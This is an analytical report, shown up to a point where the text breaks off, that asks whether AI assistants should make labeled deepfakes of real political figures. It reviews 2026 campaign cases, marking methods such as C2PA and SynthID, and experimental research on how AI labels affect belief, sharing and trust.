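# Should AI assistants create labeled synthetic media of real political figures?

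## Requests, labels and the argument that a label is enough

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that carries out requests written in ordinary language. Several assistants now produce speech, pictures and video as well as text, so a user can ask for a recording of something that never happened. Suppose a user asks for a realistic video in which a state governor seeking re-election looks into the camera and admits to taking a bribe. The governor has never said this, and the user offers to keep the caption "AI-generated" on the screen throughout. Does the caption make it acceptable for the assistant to produce the video?

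The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real case. In August 2026 Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a video in which an AI-made copy of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Cooke never said this, and her lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. His use of AI was not unusual. Researchers at Wesleyan University had counted 220 political ads made at least partly with AI by mid-October, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Only some campaigns tell viewers about the AI.

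In this report, synthetic media means audio, images or video that AI generated or altered. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media showing a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Realistic means that an ordinary viewer or listener could take the clip for a genuine recording, so an AI-generated cartoon of a governor confessing to a bribe is synthetic media but not a deepfake. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) defines deepfakes more broadly, as any video that depicts people doing or saying something they did not do. A political figure is a candidate for office, an office-holder or another person known mainly for politics.

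### How a user gets such a clip

A video generator is a neural network, a program containing a very large set of numbers that are adjusted until its output resembles the recordings in its training data. Most current generators start with random noise and refine it over many steps into frames that fit a written description. The user can add reference material, such as a photograph of the person who should appear. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), a technical report, describes a model of the same name from the Chinese company ByteDance that takes text, images, video and audio together as references and generates the picture and soundtrack jointly, with speech timed to the image. Google's *Gemini Omni* offers much the same ability inside an assistant. A subscriber describes a scene in conversation, optionally adds up to five photos, and gets a ten-second clip with sound, which they can edit by asking for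 changes. Google also lets users build an avatar that looks and sounds like them, and only the person it depicts can use it.

Cloning a voice takes even less. The software converts a short recording into a list of numbers that captures how the speaker sounds, and a speech model then reads any text in a voice that fits those numbers. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a system that needs three seconds of speech. It covers ten languages, keeps the voice the same across them, and can generate more than ten minutes of continuous speech. Alibaba released it under an open license, so anyone can download it.

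Until recently, a person who wanted both a convincing face and a convincing voice often had to combine separate tools. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a small change that provides both in one model. The researchers started with a generator that made video with sound but did not let the user choose the voice. After they added one small layer to its audio half and trained it briefly, a short reference recording determined the voice. In a test with 674 pairings of speaker and text, its voices were closer to the real speakers than those of five specialized voice-cloning systems, as measured by three separate speaker-recognition networks.

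Politicians are easy subjects for synthetic media because hours of their speeches are already public, and making it no longer takes much skill. The remaining question is what a company's assistant should do when someone asks for it. The assistant is in a different position from a model that a user has downloaded, because it can decline or write the caption, and its company can mark everything that leaves its servers.

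### Four kinds of marking

The word "label" covers several kinds of marking that work differently. A visible label is a notice people can see or hear, saying that AI made or altered the content. It may be part of the clip, or a social media service may put it next to the clip. Two other kinds are hidden from people.

| Marking | What it is | Who applies it | Who can perceive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
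| On-screen label | A visible label that is part of the picture or sound itself, such as a caption in the frame | Whoever makes or edits the clip: a user, a campaign, an assistant | Anyone who watches or listens, if they notice it |
| Platform label | A visible label that a social media service shows beside or over a post | The service, often on the uploader's word | People who see the post on that service |
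| Provenance metadata | Data stored in the file that records how it was made | The tool that generates or edits the file, or a camera | Software only |
| Invisible watermark | A signal hidden in the image or sound | The company that runs the generator | Software built to detect that signal |

Labels on AI-generated political ads vary. The Texas Tribune reviewed candidates' ads before the state's March 2026 primary. One by Ken Paxton, then running for the US Senate, showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman and disclosed the AI at the end of the video. An ad in a state legislative race ended with a narrator calling it "a parody using AI video tools". A Cornyn ad with fake footage of another rival, Wesley Hunt, carried no notice. A viewer who scrolls away after five seconds will miss a notice at the end but see a caption that stays up throughout. That is why the user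 in the opening example offers a caption for the whole clip, which is about as much as anyone could ask of an on-screen label.

The Tribune also found that YouTube had put the notice "Altered or synthetic content" on a cartoon of Donald Trump as a baby. A label like this is attached to the post, not the file, so a copy of the clip sent by private message arrives without it. Deciding which uploads need a label is harder for platforms. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) concluded that they were leaving much of that decision to users, who are supposed to declare their own AI content.

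The main kind of provenance metadata is Content Credentials, built on an open technical standard called C2PA. A generator that follows the standard writes into the file which tool produced it and when, and adds a cryptographic signature so that software can check who issued the record. Camera makers and news organizations use the same standard for genuine photographs, so a file can carry Content Credentials without being AI-made, and someone has to read the record to tell. The best-known invisible watermark is SynthID, which Google embeds in every video from the Gemini app. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced its use in OpenAI's images, and OpenAI extended it to audio in July. OpenAI uses both metadata and a watermark on images because metadata holds more information but is easily lost when people edit, convert or screenshot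 a file, while a watermark tends to last longer but reveals less.

People have to check for the hidden marks deliberately. Google invites users to upload a file and ask Gemini about it. OpenAI runs a public page that checks for its own marks and is not designed to recognize other companies' output. On a help page, OpenAI cautions that a positive result does not show that the content is accurate or presented in its proper context. A negative result is even less conclusive, since the file may have lost its marks before it was checked. Few people scrolling through a feed will check a clip that does not already seem odd to them. Hidden marks therefore affect what ordinary viewers believe mostly indirectly, when a platform's software reads them and adds a label, or when a journalist checks the file and publishes the result.

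The assistant's company adds the hidden marks whatever the user wants, but the visible label is usually the user's choice. OpenAI, for instance, tells people they can get a visible watermark on an image by asking for one in the prompt. European law divides the work similarly. The EU's code of practice on transparency assigns the marking and detection of AI content to the providers of AI systems and the labeling of deepfakes to "deployers", roughly the organizations and professionals who use them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The underlying duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

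The wording of a label also matters. "AI-generated" describes how someone made a clip but leaves open whether the event took place, because AI can also translate a real speech or clean up a real recording. A specific warning identifies a particular clip as fake, while a generic warning only reminds people that fakes exist. Most viewers would presumably read "AI-generated" on a clip of a confession as a specific warning, but they would have to make that inference quickly.

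### Six requests

The governor's confession is one of many requests an assistant might get, and an answer that suits it may not suit the others. In each of the following requests, the user is willing to include an on-screen label.

- Request A: a realistic video of a governor seeking re-election who admits to taking a bribe, with the caption "AI-generated" throughout.
- Request B: the same governor, just as realistic, in an absurd musical sketch.
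- Request C: a rival candidate's cloned voice, reading aloud posts that the rival really wrote.
- Request D: a candidate's own campaign wants the candidate's voice delivering a message in Spanish, and the candidate has consented.
- Request E: a teacher wants a labeled fake of a politician for a lesson on how to spot fakes.
- Request F: request A again, with the same governor and the same confession, as a drawn cartoon.

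Requests B to F each change something about A. B is as realistic as A but makes no plausible accusation. C uses a real person's real words in an invented performance. In D, the person whose voice is used has agreed. In E, the audience is a class whose teacher will tell them it is fake. F uses the same words as A but is not realistic.

B and F also involve satire and parody. Satire criticizes through ridicule. Parody imitates its target, either to ridicule it or only to amuse. A musical sketch about a governor could be either or both, and a campaign may call almost anything parody once someone complains. Walker reported that when a Texas candidate objected to ads that put her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas", a spokesperson for her opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, described the video as "obvious parody".

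Versions of several of these requests aired or appeared online in 2026. Van Orden's video of Cooke is close to A without the caption. Cornyn's AI images of the Democrat James Talarico as "Taxula", a vampire in a suit holding a tax bill, are similar to F, and nobody could mistake them for photographs. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described a lifelike ad similar to B, by a group called Citizens for Sanity, that shows Talarico in a dress, singing a rewritten "Favorite Things" about transgender children. The ad is more political than a purely silly sketch, and Talarico's spokesperson told PolitiFact that his opponents were "distorting James Talarico's likeness". The Tribune did something similar to E when it reprinted stills from the Texas ads with its own AI notices and red circles around the flaws, to show its readers what to look for.

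The closest match to C is also the best-documented case. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, published an 85-second ad in which a fake Talarico reads out posts that the real one wrote, mostly in 2021. Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* reports that a narrator calls it a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and the end. A source familiar with the committee's thinking defended the ad by saying that it merely visualized Talarico's own words. But the fake Talarico also comments on the posts, with lines like "oh, I love this one too", and there is no evidence that the real one ever said those. The source had no comment on them. These invented remarks move the ad from C part of the way towards A. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley,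 told Dale that he doubted most people would immediately know the ad was fake. He thought that even with genuine posts the result could reasonably count as deceptive, because watching a candidate read them "lands differently".

### The argument

The case for saying yes to the user with the caption is simple, and many people who have never spelled it out seem to accept it. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Dale that campaigns were beginning to treat synthetic media as something they could use openly "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing". Put as an argument about what an assistant may do, the thought runs like this:

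1. What is wrong with a realistic fake of a politician is that it makes people believe something false.
2. A viewer who sees a clear label does not come to believe it.
3. Those who see the clip will see the label.
4. If someone removes the label, that person is responsible and the assistant is not.

So the assistant may make the labeled clip.

The conclusion is about what is morally acceptable. A law or a company's usage policy could still forbid the clip, and an assistant could still have reasons to prefer another way of helping.

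The first premise is that deception is the only thing wrong with a fake. Hardly anyone denies that deceiving voters is wrong, but the argument needs this stronger claim because a label can only remedy harm that comes from not knowing the media is fake. Someone who thinks the governor has a say over the use of the governor's own face and voice will reject the premise however good the label is. So will someone who worries mainly about the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake. Labeled fakes might add to that advantage even if every viewer read every label, because they would show the public how good fakes have become.

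Premise 2 is a claim about psychology that experiments can test. They need to measure whether people who see the label still think the confession happened, and whether the clip still affects their judgment after they have been told it is false, which psychologists call continued influence. A viewer could know that the governor never confessed and still trust the governor a little less. A defender of the argument can grant this and keep premise 2, since the viewer holds no false belief about the clip. But to defend premise 1, they must then hold that it is acceptable to shift someone's opinion of a candidate with an invented scene, so long as the person knows it is invented.

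Premise 3 combines two predictions: that the label stays with the clip as people copy, crop and repost it, and that people notice the label when it is there. The NRSC ad shows that the first can hold when the second fails. Nobody had removed its "AI GENERATED" caption, which was on the screen for almost the whole 85 seconds. But the caption was in the bottom right corner, and for more than a minute, while the fake Talarico spoke, it was fainter and smaller than at the start. Reuters (2026) called the lettering "easy-to-miss". Farid, who detects fakes professionally, told Dale that he had missed it on first viewing.

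Premise 4 shifts from what will happen to who is responsible for it. The intuition behind it is that if a printer makes play money with "SPECIMEN" across every note, and a customer scrubs the word off and spends the notes, the customer is the counterfeiter. An opponent will ask how easily the word came off, and whether the printer knew that customers often removed it.

Premises 3 and 4 can partly substitute for each other. The defender can use premise 3 to say that nobody will be deceived, and premise 4 to say that if somebody is deceived, the assistant did not do it. A defender who accepts premise 4 can therefore admit that many copies will lose their captions and still hold that the assistant did nothing wrong. Someone confident of premise 3 hardly needs premise 4, since there will be few removals to assign blame for.

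Premise 4 applies only when someone removes the label, so it can replace only the first half of premise 3, the prediction that the label stays on. If viewers overlook a faint caption, no third person has stepped in, and the responsibility stays with whoever designed the caption, which may well be the assistant. A defender who relies on premise 4 still has to show that the caption is large enough and lasts long enough for people to notice it.

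The argument also depends heavily on how strong a version of premise 4 one accepts. On the strong version, whoever removes the label takes on all of the responsibility, whether one copy in a thousand loses its caption or nine in ten do. On a weaker version, that person takes on most of it, but a maker who could foresee the removal keeps a share. The odds of removal then matter, and premise 3 becomes relevant again as a question of degree. In practice, people who like the argument and people who distrust it probably disagree mostly about the size of the maker's share, because few would say that makers are responsible for every misuse of their work or for none.

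Nothing else in the argument can replace either of the other two premises. If people see the label and still believe the clip, it does not help that the label reached them intact, and nobody can be blamed for removing it. If something besides deception is wrong with the clip, the assistant might do wrong by making it even if premises 2, 3 and 4 are all true.

Taken literally, the argument also justifies all six requests for the same reason, provided they are clearly labeled. The confession, the musical sketch, the rival's posts, the Spanish message, the classroom fake and the cartoon would all be acceptable. Some readers will agree. Anyone who would accept E but hesitate over A, although both carry the same caption, either relies on a consideration that the four premises leave out or doubts that one of the premises holds for A.

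## Whether labels make viewers believe less

Premise 2 is that a viewer who sees a clear label does not come to believe the clip. Many experiments are relevant, but most used still pictures, written posts or ads for invented candidates, and few tested anything close to a fake confession by a real governor. In nearly all these experiments, researchers randomly assign some people to see an item with a label and others to see the same item without one, then ask both groups what they believe and whether they would share it. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the label.

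### Why viewers need one

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice a deepfake without a label. The researchers showed 1,093 people in the UK short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group watched five genuine clips, and a second watched four of those plus a deepfake by a visual-effects artist. When asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1 percent of the first group and 32.9 percent of the second said yes, so the deepfake raised no extra suspicion.

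Before a third group watched the same set as the second, the researchers explained what deepfakes are and said that at least one of the five videos was fake. Only 21.6 percent then picked the deepfake and nothing else, compared with the 20 percent expected from choosing one video at random. Nearly half picked more than one video, so the warning led many of them to doubt genuine clips. Like a generic warning, it did not identify the fake, and looking harder hardly helped people find it.

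If viewers could not identify the fake by eye in 2023, a useful label has to mark the specific clip, and viewers have to trust the label without checking it themselves.

### How far belief falls

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments on labels that mark a particular item, run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each respondent saw one social media post containing an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. One post suggested that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism.

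The first experiment had 3,223 respondents and 14 posts. A control group saw the post alone, and four groups saw it with a small banner below the picture. The "AI-Generated" banner described "media that was generated using artificial intelligence", the "Artificial" banner described "edited or digitally altered" content, and the "Manipulated" banner described "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" media. The "False" banner referred to a review by independent fact-checkers. Respondents first rated how likely they were to share the post. They then did unrelated tasks, so that the banner was no longer fresh in their minds, before rating how much they believed the post's claim.

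All four banners lowered belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a banner was at about the 42nd percentile for belief among people who saw none. The "AI-Generated" banner, which is closest to the caption in request A, had the smallest effect, lowering belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "False" and 0.27 for "Manipulated".

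The "AI-Generated" banner affected sharing even less than belief. It lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The other three banners in the first experiment did reduce willingness to share. People share things they find funny or infuriating as well as things they believe, so it is not very surprising that a label about how someone made a picture has little effect on sharing.

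Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 posts each to 1,354 people in the US and the EU and asked whether the claim in each post was true. The label was the words "AI-Generated" in the top corner of the picture. When a false claim appeared with an AI-generated picture, participants correctly rejected it 82.1 percent of the time without the label and 84.9 percent of the time with it. The label therefore lowered the error rate from 17.9 to 15.1 percent, preventing roughly one error in six.

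That result appears to weaken premise 2, but premise 2 is only about people who read the label, and the result may understate the label's effect on them. Some of Wittenberg's respondents wrote that they had not noticed the banner at first. If a third of them had missed it entirely, the effect on the rest would have been 1.5 times the reported average. Many people also doubt such pictures already, which leaves less belief for a label to reduce.

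Participants judged the claim in the post, and a person can accept that AI made the picture of an event and still think the event took place. But the clip of the governor is the only evidence that the governor confessed, so someone who understands the caption has no good reason left to believe the confession happened.

The fabricated admission of bribery is also a harder case than those Wittenberg and colleagues tested. They left out pictures that made serious allegations of personal misconduct, because they did not want to expose people to anything so damaging. They tested only still pictures, but *From AI labels to trust*, a 2026 experiment, used AI-generated videos. An explicit label made the videos seem less authentic but did not directly change viewers' trust in them or their intention to share them. So the gap between what people think of a clip's origin and what they do with it also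 appears in video.

### Labels about process and labels about harm

Labels can describe how a picture was made or warn that it may mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches in their second experiment, with 4,356 people and 29 posts. Banners mentioned the process ("generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered"), the harm (the picture "could mislead people"), or both. On average, mentioning AI lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations, mentioning alteration by 0.12 and mentioning harm by 0.14. The largest drop in either experiment, 0.34, came from a banner that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled, though the researchers found no sign that either message strengthened the other.

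All of those pictures were misleading, so the experiments cannot show what labels do to true content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with an experiment in which half the posts made true claims and half made false ones. Each half included both AI-generated and human-made pictures. The researchers considered three ways labels might work. Seeing labels might make people more careful about every post, which should improve their judgments overall. Labels might instead make people more careful only about labeled posts, which should improve judgments of those posts whether the claims were true or false. Or people might read "AI-generated" as "false", which should make them better at rejecting false claims with labeled pictures and worse at accepting true ones.

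The results fitted the third account. Participants who saw labels rejected more of the false claims with AI-generated pictures, but they also rejected more of the true ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same side effect. In two experiments with 11,044 respondents, labels on AI-generated pictures in political news posts lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Labels on text had a similar effect. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi found that people doubted labeled headlines even if they were true or a human had written them, because readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story. Lin and Zhang tested 433 people on science posts and found that disclosing AI use made correct posts less credible but false ones more credible.

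Viewers who take the caption to mean that a clip's content is false do no harm in request A, because the confession is false. The same reading does harm in requests C and D. In C, the rival candidate did write the posts that the cloned voice reads out, and some viewers who see "AI-generated" will conclude that the rival never wrote them. In D, the candidate has approved the Spanish message and presumably means every word, but the caption may make it less credible.

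A harm label would avoid this problem if people applied it only to misleading content, but platforms find it hard to judge which of millions of posts mislead. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite earlier work in which false "misinformation" labels reduced the credibility of authentic content. An assistant is better placed than a platform to make this judgment. In request A, it can tell that AI made the clip and, from the user, that the governor never said the words. It could write "This never happened" on the screen instead of "AI-generated", and the evidence from Wittenberg and colleagues suggests that the blunter wording would work somewhat better, especially if the two were combined.

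A label's design seems to make little difference to whether viewers think a picture is AI-made. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten labels that differed in tone, icon, color, position and detail. Each of the 911 participants saw eight pictures, half political and half about entertainment, either all with the same label or all without one. All ten labels made people more inclined to think that AI had made or altered a picture. "Made with AI" in plain text at the bottom had the strongest effect, with an average of 3.5 on a five-point scale, but the choice among the ten designs explained only about 0.6 percent of the variation in people's answers. The labels did not significantly change liking, commenting or sharing.

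That experiment's result is less reassuring because half of the labels were wrong. Four of the eight pictures were real, and the labels appeared on those too. The rise in average belief under these conditions fits Lewis and colleagues' finding on detection that people shift their beliefs towards the label because they have little else to go on. Gamage and colleagues also found that the label participants trusted most, a longer description modeled on Content Credentials, was not the one that most convinced them that AI was involved.

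A label's wording seems to affect what people do more than its color does. Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026), in *Combating deepfakes*, showed deepfake videos to 317 social media users in China and varied how concrete the warning was and whether it was red or white. Concrete warnings lowered engagement and raised people's intention to check whether the videos were genuine. Red helped only when the wording was concrete.

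### Arguments and recordings

The most discouraging result for labels comes from political text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Each participant then read a short argument that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written about the policy, and rated their support again on a scale from 0 to 100. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the argument, another that a human policy expert wrote it, and a third was told nothing about the author.

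The arguments moved people by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label did not significantly change that effect. The difference from no label was 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the persuasion. Inattention cannot explain the result, since 94.6 percent of the people in the AI group believed that an AI had written the text. The label also did not significantly change people's judgments of the text's accuracy or their intentions to share it.

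Gallegos and colleagues note that they chose policies on which few people have firm views, that their label presented the AI as an expert, and that their messages relied on facts and logic, which readers may find credible whatever the source. Older participants did react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Other studies have found a larger penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, and another in which the penalty nearly vanished when the message matched the reader's personality. The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds, and people can rate a text as less accurate or convincing yet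 change their minds as much as others do. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, likewise found that labeling an article lowered its perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.

This does not count much against premise 2, because an argument and a recording support a belief in different ways. An argument for paying college athletes gives reasons, and a reader can judge most of them without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. The author matters more when the text asserts facts that the reader cannot check. A recording of the governor confessing supports the belief that the governor confessed because such a recording ordinarily exists only if the governor said those words on camera. Once a viewer learns that software produced the clip, it is no longer evidence of a confession.

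A rational viewer should discount a labeled recording completely and a labeled argument hardly at all. Someone persuaded by a labeled argument may have made no mistake, and holds no false belief about who wrote it. The Gallegos result is therefore compatible with premise 2. The real-world reductions for labeled pictures, around a tenth to a third of a standard deviation, also look small compared with the complete discount that a fully attentive and rational viewer would apply.

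Campaign videos often combine real evidence with invention. When the fake Talarico in the NRSC's ad reads out posts that the real one wrote, the words are evidence of his views, however the ad is labeled. But the delivery is invented, and the label should lead viewers to disregard anything they infer from it, such as that he said these things with relish. Viewers would have to accept the words and disregard the performance at the same time, within a few seconds. No experiment described here asked people to do that.

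### What a disclaimer costs a campaign

In the experiments so far, nobody on screen was blamed for using AI. A political ad names its sponsor, so viewers can hold the label against that sponsor. Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy studied this in 2024. The center's director, Scott Babwah Brennen, explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that they invented candidates for county commission races and showed each participant two ads. Each ad had Michigan's required disclaimer, Florida's or none.

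The two wordings differ roughly as harm labels and process labels do. Michigan's states that the video has been manipulated by technical means and "depicts speech or conduct that did ...". Florida's states only that the video was made "in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, the study's roughly one thousand participants preferred the broader kind of rule, which requires a disclaimer for any use of AI.

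A disclaimer made viewers rate the candidate the ad promoted as less trustworthy and less appealing. In attack ads, it hurt the candidate who sponsored them more than the target. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* quotes Brennen as saying that viewers found the target more trustworthy and appealing than the attacker. Opinions got worse or stayed the same regardless of the candidate's party. However, participants did not know these candidates, and voters may be more forgiving of a real candidate they already support.

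As many as 37 percent of the participants did not recall any notice about AI. This is more relevant to premise 3 than to premise 2, but the figure is high for people who had agreed to watch ads for a study.

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants has since tested disclaimers on a mock ad for a mayoral candidate. It made one version with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without AI, then showed each with and without a disclaimer while viewers recorded their reactions from moment to moment. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval dropped sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, and that trust fell even when the ad contained no AI. Disclaimers in larger type measurably reduced trust, and many viewers never noticed those in smaller type. Consultants have an interest in lighter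 rules, but their result agrees with the New York University result and with the finding that labels cast doubt on true claims.

Together, the two studies show that an honest label hurts its sponsor, most of all in an attack ad, and that a small label hurts less. Campaigns will therefore tend to leave the label off, or to shrink it where the law requires one. The faint caption in the corner of the NRSC's ad fits this incentive, though the committee may have had other reasons.

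People who lose little by labeling are the most willing to do it voluntarily. They include the maker of an obvious cartoon (request F), a teacher (request E), and a campaign that expects its joke to work anyway. Someone who makes a fake confession and hopes viewers will believe it has the most to lose, but may still offer an assistant a caption to get the clip made, intending to crop it out later. The penalty also works only if viewers know whom to penalize. If an anonymous account posts the governor's fake confession, viewers who read the caption have no rival candidate to think less of.

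An assistant can add a large caption itself instead of leaving the decision to the user. This solves the incentive problem for the clips it makes, as long as nobody removes the caption.

### The clips without a label

Labels also affect how people see unlabeled items. When a platform marks some false stories as false but misses others, readers tend to find the unmarked ones more credible, apparently because they assume those stories passed a check. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that psychologists first found the effect with fact-checkers' warnings and that it persists even after researchers explain the labeling policy to participants.

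Tests of whether AI labels make unlabeled content more believable have given mixed but mostly unfavorable results. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect in their experiment on headlines. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that unlabeled content seemed more authentic to respondents after they had seen labels on some AI-generated pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made photographs, such as misleading captions on real pictures. They suggest that people may have trusted the platform to label everything that was false. Alternatively, the labels may have drawn attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception.

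The experiment also measured how well participants told true claims from false ones overall. This sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(FA), where H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, FA is the share of false claims that the person accepts, and *z* converts each share into a distance on the bell curve. A person who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. Participants without labels averaged 0.47, which is already poor, and participants with labels did slightly worse, averaging 0.41. The difference is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The labels helped with false claims that used AI-generated pictures, but this gain did not make up for the losses on other claims.

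How much this matters outside the laboratory depends on the mix of pictures people see. The researchers paired half of the AI-generated pictures with true claims and half with false ones, and they wrote the true claims themselves because they could not find enough on fact-checking sites. In a feed where most realistic AI pictures of politicians are misleading, viewers who took the label to mean a claim was false would be right more often, and the balance would improve. It would get worse as honest uses such as request D became common.

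The implied truth effect also exposes a gap in premise 2, which concerns only what viewers believe about the labeled clip. A voter could read and understand the caption on the governor's confession, and so be less suspicious of the next clip, which has no caption. If that clip is fake, the assistant's clip would have contributed slightly to a false belief about something else. Labeling the confession is still better than leaving it unlabeled, which would mislead people directly, but the effect makes it important how complete labeling is. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of four platforms, found disclosures on at most half of the AI-generated posts in its riskier subject areas. People who want their fakes believed are the least likely to label them, so the unlabeled fakes will tend to be the most harmful ones. Voters who have learned from labeled fakes to look for a caption may find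 Van Orden's video of Cooke, which had none, a little more convincing.

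## How fakes affect viewers who know they are fake

If people overlook or distrust a label, a larger caption from a more credible source might solve that. The argument has a more serious problem if a clip still affects people who read the caption and believe it. Someone who knows throughout that AI made a clip of the governor confessing to bribery might still come to think that the governor takes bribes, which would count against premise 2. Or they might like the governor less without believing the accusation, which is a problem only for premise 1, that deception is the only thing wrong with a fake.

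### Guilty because of a fake confession

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested something very close to request A. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, and preregistered each one, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. In the first two, American participants read a short introduction to John Carter, an invented local government official. They then watched a 60-second video that appears to show him, secretly filmed in a bar, admitting that he took a bribe.

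The researchers made three versions of this video. The first was unedited footage of an actor playing Carter. The second, the fake, kept the script but used face-swapping software to give Carter another actor's face. In the third, the control, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words, so the control group's answers show how guilty Carter seems to people who never hear him confess.

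Before watching the fake, some participants read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, "impossible to say", is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake. Participants also explained their ratings in their own words.

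The third experiment kept the warning but changed almost everything else. British participants watched a two-minute video in which Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, confesses to eating meat. A generative model produced the fake from a single three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story. This experiment had no control group.

The table shows the share of participants in each group who judged the person guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason.

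| Experiment | Control (no audible confession) | Fake, no warning | Fake, specific warning | Warned viewers who agreed that the video was fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Carter) | 12.0% | no such group | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 2 (Carter) | 10.4% | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| 3 (Palmer) | no such group | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

The second experiment has the fullest set of comparisons, and in it the warning lowered the share who judged Carter guilty from 86.5 to 47.1 percent. Since 10.4 percent of the control group judged him guilty, the warning removed about half of the fake's effect. The average ratings were 2.14 without the warning, 0.62 with it and −0.29 in the control group, so by that measure the warning removed just over three-fifths of the effect.

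A generic warning that deepfakes exist lowered the average rating almost as much, to 0.73, but did not make people more likely to think this particular video was fake. Warnings may therefore work partly by making people more reluctant to judge anyone guilty on the basis of a video, and only partly by persuading them that the clip is fake.

The last column of the table matters most for premise 2, though in the second experiment it also includes people who had seen only the generic warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the fake with the warning agreed that it was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on what Carter says in it to conclude that he was guilty. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for everyone who had seen the warning. People who had seen the fake with the warning also rated Carter 1.32 points less suitable for a public position than the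 control group did, on the same seven-point scale.

Clark and Lewandowsky describe the people in the last column as knowing that the video was fake, which is slightly stronger than their measure supports. They grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together, so the column seems to include people who answered only "maybe yes". Someone who thinks a confession may be fake also thinks it may be real, and can reasonably lean towards guilt. Many warned viewers were unsure whether the video was a deepfake. Warned viewers' average rating on that question was 1.27 in the first experiment and 0.76 in the third, where 1 means "maybe yes".

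Many people also agreed with the warning without relying on it. In all three experiments, those who agreed that the video was fake were more likely to mention something they had noticed in it, such as visual defects, than to mention the warning. The warning appeared to come from a social media platform. A caption that the clip's maker puts in the frame might be more convincing, because makers usually have little reason to claim falsely that their clip is fake.

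Clark and Lewandowsky's main caveat is that the scenario was fictional. Carter does not exist, so participants judged an invented man from an invented recording that was also a fake within the story. The researchers call this a "nested fiction" and accept that some participants may have lost track of its layers. They point out that few people who watch a crime film conclude that the villain is innocent because the film is fiction, and nobody would say that the audience had been fooled. In the same way, a participant could agree that the video was fake and still answer that Carter took the money, because he says so in the story.

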